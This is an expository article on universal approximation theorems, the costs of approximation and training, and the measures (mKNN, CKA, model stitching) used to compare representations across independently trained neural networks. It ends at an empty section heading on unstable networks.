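# Universal approximation theorems and whether independently trained neural networks learn similar representations

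## Networks, functions and representations

Roughly, universal approximation theorems show that some network in a suitable family of artificial neural networks can approximate any given continuous function as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within a closed and bounded region and the network can be as large as necessary. A second line of research compares the representations of separately trained networks, meaning the numbers they produce internally for the same photograph or sentence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that these representations are growing more alike as networks become larger and more capable.

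Some researchers have connected universal approximation to the similarity of learned representations. They reason that if all large networks can compute the same functions, the details of their construction may matter little, and independently trained networks may develop similar representations. This argument draws a conclusion about how networks compute from a premise about which functions they can compute, and the distinction between the two is important.

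### Layers, weights and training

A neural network consists of many units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the results, and adds another adjustable number called the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.3 outputs 0.3 for the inputs 2 and 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the total is −1.7, so the unit outputs 0.

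In a feedforward network the units stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, writes a single layer as

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights, b the list of biases, and σ the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The whole network is a chain of such layers. The nonlinearity matters: without σ, a chain of any length would collapse into one weighted sum. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the arrangement of layers, widths and activation functions is the architecture.

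Training is the search for good weights. It needs a set of examples and a loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones (the average squared difference, say). Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss at the old weights)

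Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times, usually with a small random batch of examples each time.

A network's weights start as random numbers. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, so it determines the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same architecture, data and loss but different seeds generally finish with different weights. The loss is typically not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights (Petersen and Zech, 2024, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*), so gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to reach the lowest point. Networks count as independently trained if they differ at least in their seed. They may also differ in data, architecture or objective.

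### Function and representation

The function of a network is the map from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the network computes it. A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a chosen inner layer produces for an input. If the layer has 500 units, the representation of a photograph is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a thousand photographs give a thousand points.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer produces a vector for every token, which is a fragment of text or a patch of an image. Comparing networks using one vector per input therefore requires choosing how to get it from the token vectors, and this choice can determine whether two networks appear similar. Huh and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a text. When they used only the last token, they saw no strong sign of alignment between language and vision models.

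Choosing an inner layer also cuts the network in two. The encoder is the part from the input to that layer, the decoder the part from the layer to the output. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, write the training loss in terms of the two halves. With h for the encoder, g for the decoder, and yᵢ for the wanted output on input xᵢ, it is

L = ½ × average over i of ‖g(h(xᵢ)) − yᵢ‖²

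This formula depends on the encoder only through the decoder's output. If the decoder exactly undoes a change to the encoder, the loss and the function the network computes both stay the same.

One such change is to reorder the units of a layer and reorder the outgoing weights to match, which leaves every output the same. Another is to multiply one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3. The unit's value triples on every input, because tripling a number before the ReLU has the same effect as tripling it after, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the change. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give a more general case in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be the table of representations, with one row per input, and W the weights that act on it next. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W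 leaves their product unchanged, because XAA⁻¹W = XW, so nothing downstream changes.

If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks.

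### What it could mean for two representations to align

The strictest standard requires identical coordinates, so that unit 7 of one network takes the same value as unit 7 of the other on every input. Researchers rarely apply it to independently trained networks because the numbering of units is arbitrary. A more sensible test allows the units to be reordered, but it is still demanding because each unit needs a counterpart that responds in the same way.

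A looser standard counts two representations as the same if a rotation or reflection carries one cloud of points onto the other. Rotations and reflections preserve every distance between points. Conversely, if the distances between corresponding points are the same in both clouds, a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a shift, will match the points.

There are two ways to loosen this test. One is to allow any invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear the cloud as well as rotate it. This can change distances, but anything a weighted sum could extract from the first representation can still be extracted from the second by another weighted sum. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) describe matching units as a test of a representation's form, rotation as a test of its geometric shape, and a linear map as a test of its information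 content.

The other direction still compares geometry but uses a weaker criterion. Two networks might place inputs at different distances from each other and still give each input the same nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that equal distances imply the same ranking of distances, and that the same ranking implies the same nearest neighbours, but neither converse holds. Linear equivalence falls outside this ordering, because a strong enough stretch can change a point's nearest neighbours.

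Researchers disagree about which of these should count as similarity. One argument for the linear standard, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and colleagues in 2017, is that the next layer can reverse any invertible linear map, so the map makes no difference to the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues objected that stretching a representation affects training, since in the linear case gradient descent converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Their more damaging objection concerns layers with at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison. If the inputs' vectors in such a layer are linearly independent, some invertible linear map carries them onto any other such set, so a measure unaffected by these maps would give every such representation the same score. Some layers are that wide, especially in image networks. Kornblith and colleagues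 preferred a measure that is unchanged by rotations and uniform rescaling but not by other linear maps.

### Measuring alignment

Most such measures start from the similarity matrix, or kernel. For m inputs, this is an m × m matrix K whose entry K(i, j) is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding components. If the rows of X are the representations, then K = XXᵀ. Applying a rotation U to the representations leaves K unchanged, because (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. K also determines the distance between any two representations, since the squared distance between i and j is K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j). Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so a layer of 500 units and one of 4,000 give matrices of the same size. Even an image network and a language network can be compared if one receives photographs and the other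 their captions.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, uses only the neighbours. For each input i, let A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in network A and B(i) the corresponding set in network B. Then

mKNN = (1/mk) × sum over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)|

where the bars count the inputs that the two sets share. The score is 1 if all the neighbour sets agree and 0 if none of them overlap. Unrelated representations do not score 0, however. A random set of k neighbours out of the m − 1 other inputs will contain any particular one with probability k/(m − 1), and that fraction is the chance level, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show for independent representations. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,000 images, or with 1,024 pairs of images and captions, which puts chance at about 0.01.

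An example with four photographs is small enough to work through by hand. The chosen layer of network A has two ReLU units. Network B is network A with the first unit tripled and that unit's outgoing weights divided by 3, as above, so the two networks compute the same function. Network C maps the photograph of the truck to a different point.

| Input | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Position in C | Nearest in C |
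|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | dog | (0, 0) | car | (0, 0) | dog |
| Dog | (1, 0) | cat | (3, 0) | truck | (1, 0) | cat |
| Car | (0, 2) | truck | (0, 2) | cat | (0, 2) | cat |
| Truck | (1, 2) | car | (3, 2) | dog | (3, 0) | dog |

With k = 1, networks A and C agree on the nearest neighbour of the cat and of the dog but disagree on the other two, so their mKNN is 2/4 = 0.5, against a chance level of 1/3. Networks A and B always produce the same outputs, yet they agree on no nearest neighbours, so their mKNN is 0, which is below chance. The choice of k affects what mKNN measures. With k = 2, A and B have the same two nearest neighbours for every input (the cat's are the dog and the car), so their mKNN rises to 1, against a chance level of 2/3.

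Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole similarity matrices. First shift each cloud so that its average lies at the origin. Then, for representations X and Y in their linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. This is the same as writing out the two centred similarity matrices as long lists of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from 0 to 1. For networks A and B the numerator is 3² + 4² = 25 and the denominator √17 × √97, or about 40.6, which gives a CKA of 0.62.

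That 0.62 is only 0.09 above chance. According to a formula in Shi and colleagues, pairing the four inputs of A with those of B at random would give a CKA of 0.53 on average. Unlike the chance level of mKNN, that of CKA depends on the representations themselves. Gröger and colleagues show that it grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. CKA also differs from mKNN in that it counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues doubted that the precise similarity of unrelated inputs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, should matter much.

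Model stitching tests compatibility directly by joining the encoder of one trained network to the decoder of another. The experimenter freezes the weights of both and trains only a small connecting layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of the combined network minus the loss of the network that supplied the decoder. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) uses relative accuracy instead. Both measures are easy to interpret, for example as a drop of three percentage points in accuracy. The results can also be asymmetric, since the first network's encoder may work with the second network's decoder while the reverse combination fails.

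The connecting layer has to be simple, normally linear, because a powerful one could learn to turn any representation into any other. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, particularly at later layers. But simplicity may not be enough. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier position in another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer had learned to produce a representation that differed from the one the decoder normally receives but worked just as well.

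Bansal and colleagues describe two extremes. In their "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internals. In their "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones. Van Rossem and Saxe describe their approach as "motivated by universal approximation theorems". If a large network can behave like an arbitrary smooth function, perhaps one can also treat its encoder and decoder as arbitrary smooth functions, and predict how representations develop without reference to the architecture. But the theorems concern functions, and networks A and B compute the same function without sharing a single nearest neighbour. Does the fact that all large networks can approximate the same functions give any reason to expect similar representations?

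## What universal approximation theorems guarantee

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that, for a given target function and error tolerance, some network, possibly an enormous one, approximates the function within that tolerance. This does not imply that all large networks can approximate the same functions.

### The classical theorems

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. With N hidden units, such a network computes

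G(x) = sum over j from 1 to N of αⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here x is a list of n numbers, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of unit j, and αⱼ is its outgoing weight. The activation function σ has to be continuous and sigmoidal, which means that it approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones. The inputs come from the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The theorem is then:

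For every continuous function f on the cube and every ε > 0, there exist a number of units N and a choice of weights and biases such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

The error stays below ε at every point, which is a stronger guarantee than a small average error. N is chosen after the function and ε, and may depend on both. Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and the theorem does not provide a single N that works for every function.

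A classifier's function jumps from one label to another, so it is not continuous. Cybenko proved that a network can still match the labels to within ε everywhere except on a part of the cube with volume less than ε.

In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a version that replaces the cube with any compact (closed and bounded) set. Their activation function may have jumps, as long as it never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. They also proved that, for any probability distribution over the inputs, a network can closely approximate practically any function used in applications, including discontinuous ones, except on a set of inputs with small probability. They concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do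 not fully determine. That is correct, although the number of hidden units may be too small by many orders of magnitude.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild conditions on the discontinuities of the activation function σ, networks with one hidden layer are universal exactly when σ is not a polynomial. ReLU networks are therefore universal, although ReLU is not sigmoidal.

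It is easy to see why polynomials fail. If σ(t) = t², every unit computes a quadratic function of the input, and a weighted sum of quadratics is still quadratic, however many units the layer has. For the other direction, suppose that σ is smooth and that there is a single input x. Two hidden units can compute

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

which approaches xσ′(wx + b) as h shrinks. At w = 0 this is x times the constant σ′(b), so two units can come as close as desired to the function x. Repeating the step k times gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b, and if σ is not a polynomial, some b makes that derivative nonzero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x and every polynomial. By a classical theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials in turn approximate every continuous function on a closed interval. Leshno and colleagues extend the argument to rough activation functions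 and to several inputs.

Approximation can also fail if the network has no biases. With σ(t) = sin t and no biases, every network computes an odd function, one whose value at −x is minus its value at x. No such network can approximate cos x on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a bias lets the network compute cos x exactly, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose that there are continuous functions on the cube that the networks cannot approximate. The functions they can approximate then form a closed linear space that is smaller than the space of all continuous functions. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a nonzero linear rule that turns each continuous function into a number and turns every network's function into zero. By the Riesz representation theorem, this rule is an integral against a signed measure μ, which attaches positive or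 negative weight to regions of the cube. For every w and b, then,

∫ σ(w · x + b) dμ(x) = 0

Multiplying w and b by a larger and larger factor steepens the sigmoid into a step that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. So μ gives zero total weight to every piece that a flat cut can slice off the cube. Steps in a given direction combine into any reasonable function of w · x, including sines and cosines, so the Fourier transform of μ is zero everywhere. Only the zero measure has this property, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was nonzero.

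The argument establishes that a suitable network exists without producing one. It therefore gives no indication of how many units the network needs.

### A construction and its cost

When there is only one input, the network can be built by hand. This construction comes from Sutherland's lecture notes, *Universal Approximation* (2025). Let g be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than M, so moving the input by a distance s changes g by at most M × s. The hidden units are step units, which output 1 if their total is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

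Place breakpoints at 0, ε/M, 2ε/M and so on, and give each breakpoint a unit that switches on when x reaches it. The outgoing weight of the first unit is g(0). The outgoing weight of every later unit is the change in g since the previous breakpoint. For any input x, the units that are on are those up to the last breakpoint b that x has passed. Their weights add up to

g(0) + (change to the second breakpoint) + … + (change to b) = g(b)

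Since x lies at most ε/M beyond b, the true value g(x) differs from g(b) by at most M × ε/M = ε. The construction uses about M/ε units.

With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, the construction uses 1,000 units, spaced 0.001 apart. Take g(x) = sin(10x), whose slope never exceeds 10. At x = 0.3147, 315 units are on and the network outputs sin(3.14), or about 0.0016. The true value is about −0.0054, so the error is 0.007. Step units are unsuitable for gradient descent because they are flat almost everywhere, but Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* replaces each step with a steep sigmoid or the difference between two ReLU units with large outgoing weights.

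The same idea works with more inputs if we divide the cube into small cells and make the network output a constant on each. Detecting a cell takes a second hidden layer. For each coordinate, two units in the first layer check whether the input lies between the cell's two edges, and a unit in the second layer switches on only if this holds for every coordinate. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) counts about (M/ε)ᵈ cells for d inputs and a slope limit of M.

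| Inputs | Cells for M = 10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10³⁰ |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 10²³⁵² |

This growth is an example of the curse of dimensionality. Sutherland points out that arbitrary continuous functions require exponential size, so the growth is not just a weakness of the construction. Even with a limit on its slope, a function can vary almost independently from one small region to the next, so the network has to store information about each region.

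Smoother targets need fewer hidden units. For networks with one hidden layer and n ≥ 2 inputs, Hutter shows that the hardest targets with m derivatives of bounded size require a number of units that grows at least like (1/ε)^((n−1)/m). For ten inputs and ε = 0.01, this expression is 10¹⁸ when m = 1 but only 100 when m = 9. The bound also includes a constant factor that depends on n and m, so these figures show the trend and not the actual number of units. Cybenko had already guessed that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

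### Barron's rate

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of functions that avoids this growth. The condition concerns the target's Fourier representation, which writes f as a combination of waves. Let |f̂(ω)| be the magnitude of the wave with frequency vector ω. Barron's measure of complexity is

C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω

C is the sum of the waves' magnitudes, each multiplied by the wave's frequency, so rapid oscillations count for more. A single wave of height 1 and frequency 5 has C = 5. So does a mixture of a thousand waves of height 0.001 and frequency 5 that run in different directions.

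If C is finite, then for every N there is a network with one hidden layer of N sigmoidal units that satisfies

average squared error ≤ (2rC)² / N

where r is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs. The average can use any probability distribution on the ball. With r = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 100/N, so a million units are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.01. The number of inputs does not appear in this calculation. The million is not directly comparable with the 10³⁰ cells above, however, because the grid keeps the error small at every point and covers every function within the slope limit.

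The proof uses random sampling. Barron's condition lets one write the target as an average over infinitely many possible units. Suppose one draws N of these units at random and averages them. Zhao shows that if no unit's mean squared output exceeds B², the expected squared error is at most B²/N. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so some network of N units has a squared error of at most B²/N.

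Barron also compared these networks with methods that combine N functions chosen in advance, such as polynomial terms, and adjust only the coefficients. For the same class of targets, the worst-case squared error of any such method shrinks no faster than on the order of (1/N)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error at that rate takes 32 times as many terms, whereas Barron's bound for networks halves when N doubles. Networks have this advantage because their hidden units adapt to the target. This is a reason to expect a network's inner layer to depend on the function it computes, but the theorem does not determine which units a network will use.

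Barron warned that C may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the network must be exponentially large. A function with enough bounded derivatives has a finite C, but C can still be large. Barron listed many functions for which C grows only like the number of inputs or its square root. Even for these, he knew of no algorithm that would provably find an accurate network in polynomial time, although he showed that optimizing one unit at a time preserves the 1/N rate.

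### Deep networks, transformers and computer arithmetic

The classical theorems fix the depth and let the width grow, while others limit the width and let the depth grow. Zhao reports that for ReLU networks with d inputs and k outputs, a width on the order of the larger of d + 1 and k can be enough if the depth is unlimited and the error is measured as an average. For a network that sorts 28 × 28 images into ten classes, this would mean layers of about 785 units.

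Depth also changes which activation functions work. Sutherland credits Kidger and Lyons (2020) with showing that deep, narrow networks can be universal even with polynomial activations. This does not contradict Leshno and colleagues, whose result concerns a single hidden layer. With a polynomial activation, a single hidden layer can only produce polynomials up to a fixed degree, but adding layers can raise that degree. Squaring a number once gives degree 2, while squaring it in ten successive layers gives degree 1,024.

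Transformers have their own version of the theorem. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) cites a result of Yun and colleagues that transformers can approximate any continuous map from sequences to sequences on a compact domain. The result requires positional encodings, which are numbers added to each token's vector to mark its place in the sequence. Without them, reordering the tokens would only reorder the outputs.

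Halverson also notes that a transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of successive steps per run and provably cannot solve problems that need more. This is compatible with the universality theorem, which allows a different, larger transformer for each target and error. A transformer can gain steps without adding layers by writing out intermediate tokens and reading them back. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write that there is still no comprehensive theory of how depth, width and the other parts of a transformer jointly determine what it can express.

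All of these theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round, which can ruin a construction that works on paper. To approximate x⁶, for example, the argument of Leshno and colleagues subtracts nearly equal outputs and divides by h⁶. With h = 0.001, the outgoing weights are around 10¹⁸ or more. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so the rounding errors would swamp the answer.

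The input can also be treated as a string of d bits, which is how a computer stores it. Sutherland notes that a single hidden layer of step units can then represent every function from d bits to one bit exactly. The width required is exponential in d, and even a 28 × 28 image with one bit per pixel has about 10²³⁶ possible values. But functions that a computer can evaluate quickly need much smaller networks. If a program always finishes within T steps, some network of size proportional to T² computes the same function. As with Barron's condition, the size of the network depends on the structure of the target function.

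### A fixed network is not universal

Universal approximation is a property of a whole family of networks with no limit on their size, and a single finite network normally lacks it. For example, the output of a network with one input and 1,000 step units is constant on each of at most 1,001 pieces of the interval from 0 to 1, whatever its weights. The function cos(1001πx) alternates between 1 and −1 at 1,002 points of that interval. At least one piece must therefore contain both a point where the function is 1 and a point where it is −1, and the network's output is wrong by at least 1 at one of them.

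Two more units are enough to halve this error, to at most 0.5. One unit stays on for every input and provides a starting value of 0.5. The other 1,001 units switch the output between 0.5 and −0.5 each time the wave crosses zero. The networks with 1,000 and 1,002 units therefore differ in capacity, even though they belong to the same universal family. Hutter's lower bound shows more generally that, for two or more inputs, any activation function and any width, there is some smooth function that every network of that width misses by at least a fixed amount.

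With a specially constructed activation function, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function, an exception that Hutter describes as pathological. The construction takes all polynomials whose coefficients are fractions and joins copies of them end to end along the number line to make one smooth activation function. A single unit can then approximate a target function on an interval, using a bias that shifts the input to a stretch of the line where the polynomial is close to the target. Combining this construction with a theorem of Kolmogorov gives the fixed-size network, which for ten inputs has 903 units in the first hidden layer and 43 in the second.

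Such a network encodes the complexity of the target function in its biases, which may have to be huge. Two nearly identical functions may also need biases that are far apart, with bad approximations everywhere in between. Gradient descent changes parameters in small steps, so it would be unlikely to get from one set of biases to the other. The example shows that the number of units is a poor measure of capacity unless the activation function is reasonable.

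### What the theorems leave out

Apart from results like Barron's, the theorems do not give a usable network size. They also give no method for finding the weights, and a network that can represent a function may not learn it.

The guarantee applies only inside the region. In the network built above for sin(10x), all the units stay on once x exceeds 0.999, so it outputs sin(9.99), or about −0.54, for every larger input. At x = 1.3 the true value is about 0.42. Other networks that are equally accurate between 0 and 1 could give quite different outputs at 1.3, since the theorem doesn't constrain them there. With several inputs, most of the region may contain no data. Covering an interval with points 0.01 apart takes about 100 points, but Bandeira and colleagues calculate that the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube takes 10¹⁰ points.

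The theorems also do not imply that the weights are unique. The step construction works with 1,000 breakpoints or with 1,500, and the breakpoints can be unevenly spaced as long as no gap is too wide.

The theorem constrains the inner layers even less, because the condition |G(x) − f(x)| < ε applies only to outputs. Suppose the target is flat between 0 and 0.5 and steep afterwards. With evenly spaced breakpoints, the inputs 0.1 and 0.4 differ in 300 of the 1,000 hidden units. Sutherland observes that placing breakpoints only where the function changes requires fewer units. In that smaller network, 0.1 and 0.4 have identical representations, yet both networks satisfy the theorem.

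Bandeira and colleagues discuss autoencoders, where the inner layer is the main object of interest. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input from that list. They note that, by the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently large encoder and decoder can approximate any continuous functions. But they add that without further constraints the compressed representation may have no useful geometry, and that nearby inputs need not receive nearby representations.

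### Other universal families

Many families of functions besides neural networks are universal. Polynomials, with no limit on their degree, are the oldest example. Cybenko mentions sums of sines and cosines, and Sutherland points out that decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, are also universal.

A standard tool for proving such results is the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It applies to a family of continuous functions on a compact set if sums, multiples and products of members are also members, if at every point some member is nonzero, and if for any two points some member takes different values at them. The family can then approximate every continuous function on the set. Sutherland uses it for sums of exponentials,

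sum over i of aᵢ exp(wᵢ · x)

The product of two exponentials is another exponential, because exp(u · x) exp(v · x) = exp((u + v) · x), and the remaining conditions are easy to check.

Kernel methods also use sums of this form. They predict with a weighted sum of similarities between the input x and a set of reference points w, and exp(w · x) is one possible similarity. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − w‖²/2), is exp(w · x) multiplied by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on w. Neither factor is ever zero, so sums of Gaussian kernels are universal too.

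Universality does not by itself imply that networks learn similar representations, because very different kinds of models can approximate the same function. A polynomial works with powers of the inputs, a decision tree assigns each input to a leaf, and a Gaussian kernel method compares each input with reference points. All three can approximate the same continuous target, the tree with many small constant steps, but their intermediate quantities have little in common. If independently trained networks do develop similar representations, the explanation must involve something more specific than universality, such as their architecture, training or data.

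## Why a network that can represent a function may not learn it

Universal approximation does not guarantee that training will find a function the network can represent, so separately trained networks may compute different functions. Training may take too long to find suitable weights, or the training examples may fit more than one function. Even a network that classifies every example correctly may misclassify an input after a tiny change to it.

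### Finding the weights

Training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit, as Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, proved. Given inputs xᵢ and wanted outputs yᵢ, the task is to find the weights w that minimize

average over i of (max(0, w · xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here it is NP-hard even to get within a large factor of the smallest possible error. This means that no algorithm can do so for every case in time polynomial in the case's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

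The hard part is deciding which examples should turn the unit on, meaning that its total is positive. Once that pattern is fixed, finding the best weights is a convex problem that standard methods solve quickly. But 100 examples allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns. The problem becomes easy if some choice of weights fits every example exactly, because the unit must then be on where the target output yᵢ is positive and off where yᵢ is zero. Linear programming can then find the weights in polynomial time. With two or more units, the target outputs no longer determine what each unit contributes, and Goel and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even when an exact fit exists.

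These theorems concern the hardest possible datasets. Practical training needs only a low loss on the data at hand, and it can use a larger network than the target requires. The freedom to use a larger network may matter a great deal. For weights and inputs of bounded size, Goel and colleagues show that, under a plausible hardness assumption, an algorithm that must return a single ReLU needs time that grows like 2^(1/ε²) to get within ε of the smallest error. An earlier algorithm that may return a different type of function needs only about 2^(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these times are 2¹⁰⁰ and 1,024.

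### Learning parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A single hidden layer of n step units computes the parity of n bits exactly. Every incoming weight is 1, and the biases are set so that the first unit switches on when the input contains at least one 1, the second when it contains at least two, and so on. The outgoing weights alternate between 1 and −1. An input with three ones switches on three units, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four ones, the output is 0. The same network computes the parity of only some of the bits if the incoming weights from the others are 0.

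Now suppose that the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, picked at random from the 2ⁿ possible subsets. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved that the gradient of the loss is almost the same for every subset. If F_h(w) is the loss at weights w for target h, then

average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − average gradient‖² ≤ G² / 2ⁿ

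where G² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For n = 30 the denominator is 1,073,741,824, so the gradient for a typical target differs from the average gradient by at most about G/32,768. An estimate from B random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B. Detecting the difference would therefore take about 2³⁰ examples per step, which is as many as there are 30-bit inputs.

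The proof is short for the squared loss. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, p(x) is the network's output, and g(x) is the gradient of that output. The gradient of the loss is the average of (p(x) − h(x))g(x) over all inputs, and only the average of h(x)g(x) depends on the target h. Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a fixed function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to at most the function's average square, which means the average squared correlation is at most 1/2ⁿ of that average square. Summing this over the components of g gives the bound.

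The bound applies to any architecture, since a bigger network changes only G. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to compute any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than chance.

A lack of capacity or data does not explain this failure. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. For n = 30, 40 random examples are enough to identify the subset more than 99.9% of the time.

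Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the random choice of subset, but standard networks also struggle with a single fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent with added noise. It proves that training on a parity of k bits makes only exponentially small progress unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in k, even though k + 1 units can compute the parity. For almost all weights, the gradient is so small that the noise dominates and the weights wander at random. The theorem's constants are loose, so with starting weights of variance 1 it covers only parities of more than about 1,000 bits, far above the 30 at which the experiments failed.

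Unusual set-ups avoid the problem. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time with small batches and a careful initialization that does not depend on the parity. Small batches help because the gradient on a single example still depends on that example's label, even though the average gradient over all inputs hardly depends on the target. Shoshani and Shamir call such networks contrived because their starting weights in effect program them to carry out Gaussian elimination. Whether a function is hard to learn depends on the architecture, initialization and training method as well as the function.

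### How much the examples determine

Even if training searched perfectly, limited data would still be a problem. Sutherland shows that for any labelling of any finite set of distinct points, a universal family contains a function that matches it. Some member will therefore fit the training examples whatever their labels are, so the fit alone is no reason to trust its output on other inputs.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, calculated how many examples are necessary if all one knows about a function is that networks approximate it well. An example is the exact value of the function at a point of the d-dimensional unit cube, and the algorithm may process these values in any way, so the result covers gradient descent and every alternative to it. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε at every point takes at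 least on the order of

ε^(−d)

examples. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, this is 10,000 examples in two dimensions, 10²⁰ in ten, and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for a 28 × 28 image.

The number of examples needed stays this high even if small networks can approximate the function. Suppose the best network with N weights has an error of 1/N. Then 100 weights are enough for an error of 0.01, but in ten dimensions an algorithm would need at least about 10²⁰ examples to guarantee that accuracy.

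So many examples are necessary because a small ReLU network can produce a narrow spike in one place and output zero everywhere else. Dividing the cube into cells with sides of about ε gives about ε^(−d) cells, each of which could contain a spike with a height of about ε. An algorithm with no example from a cell cannot determine whether that cell contains a spike.

Training normally minimizes an average error, however, which a narrow spike hardly affects. For the root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender found a much smaller gap. If the approximation error falls quickly enough as networks grow, some method needs only roughly ε^(−2) examples, or slightly more, to reach an error of ε in any number of dimensions. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 examples. They add that this method may not be computationally efficient. This result is closer to ordinary practice, but the first matters in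 scientific computing, where users may need a guarantee at every point.

Knowing more about the target function can also close the gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that for classical families of smooth functions, algorithms can reach the full accuracy that polynomials allow from a matching number of examples. Limiting the size of the weights does not close the gap, so neither would weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training.

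### Accurate but unstable networks

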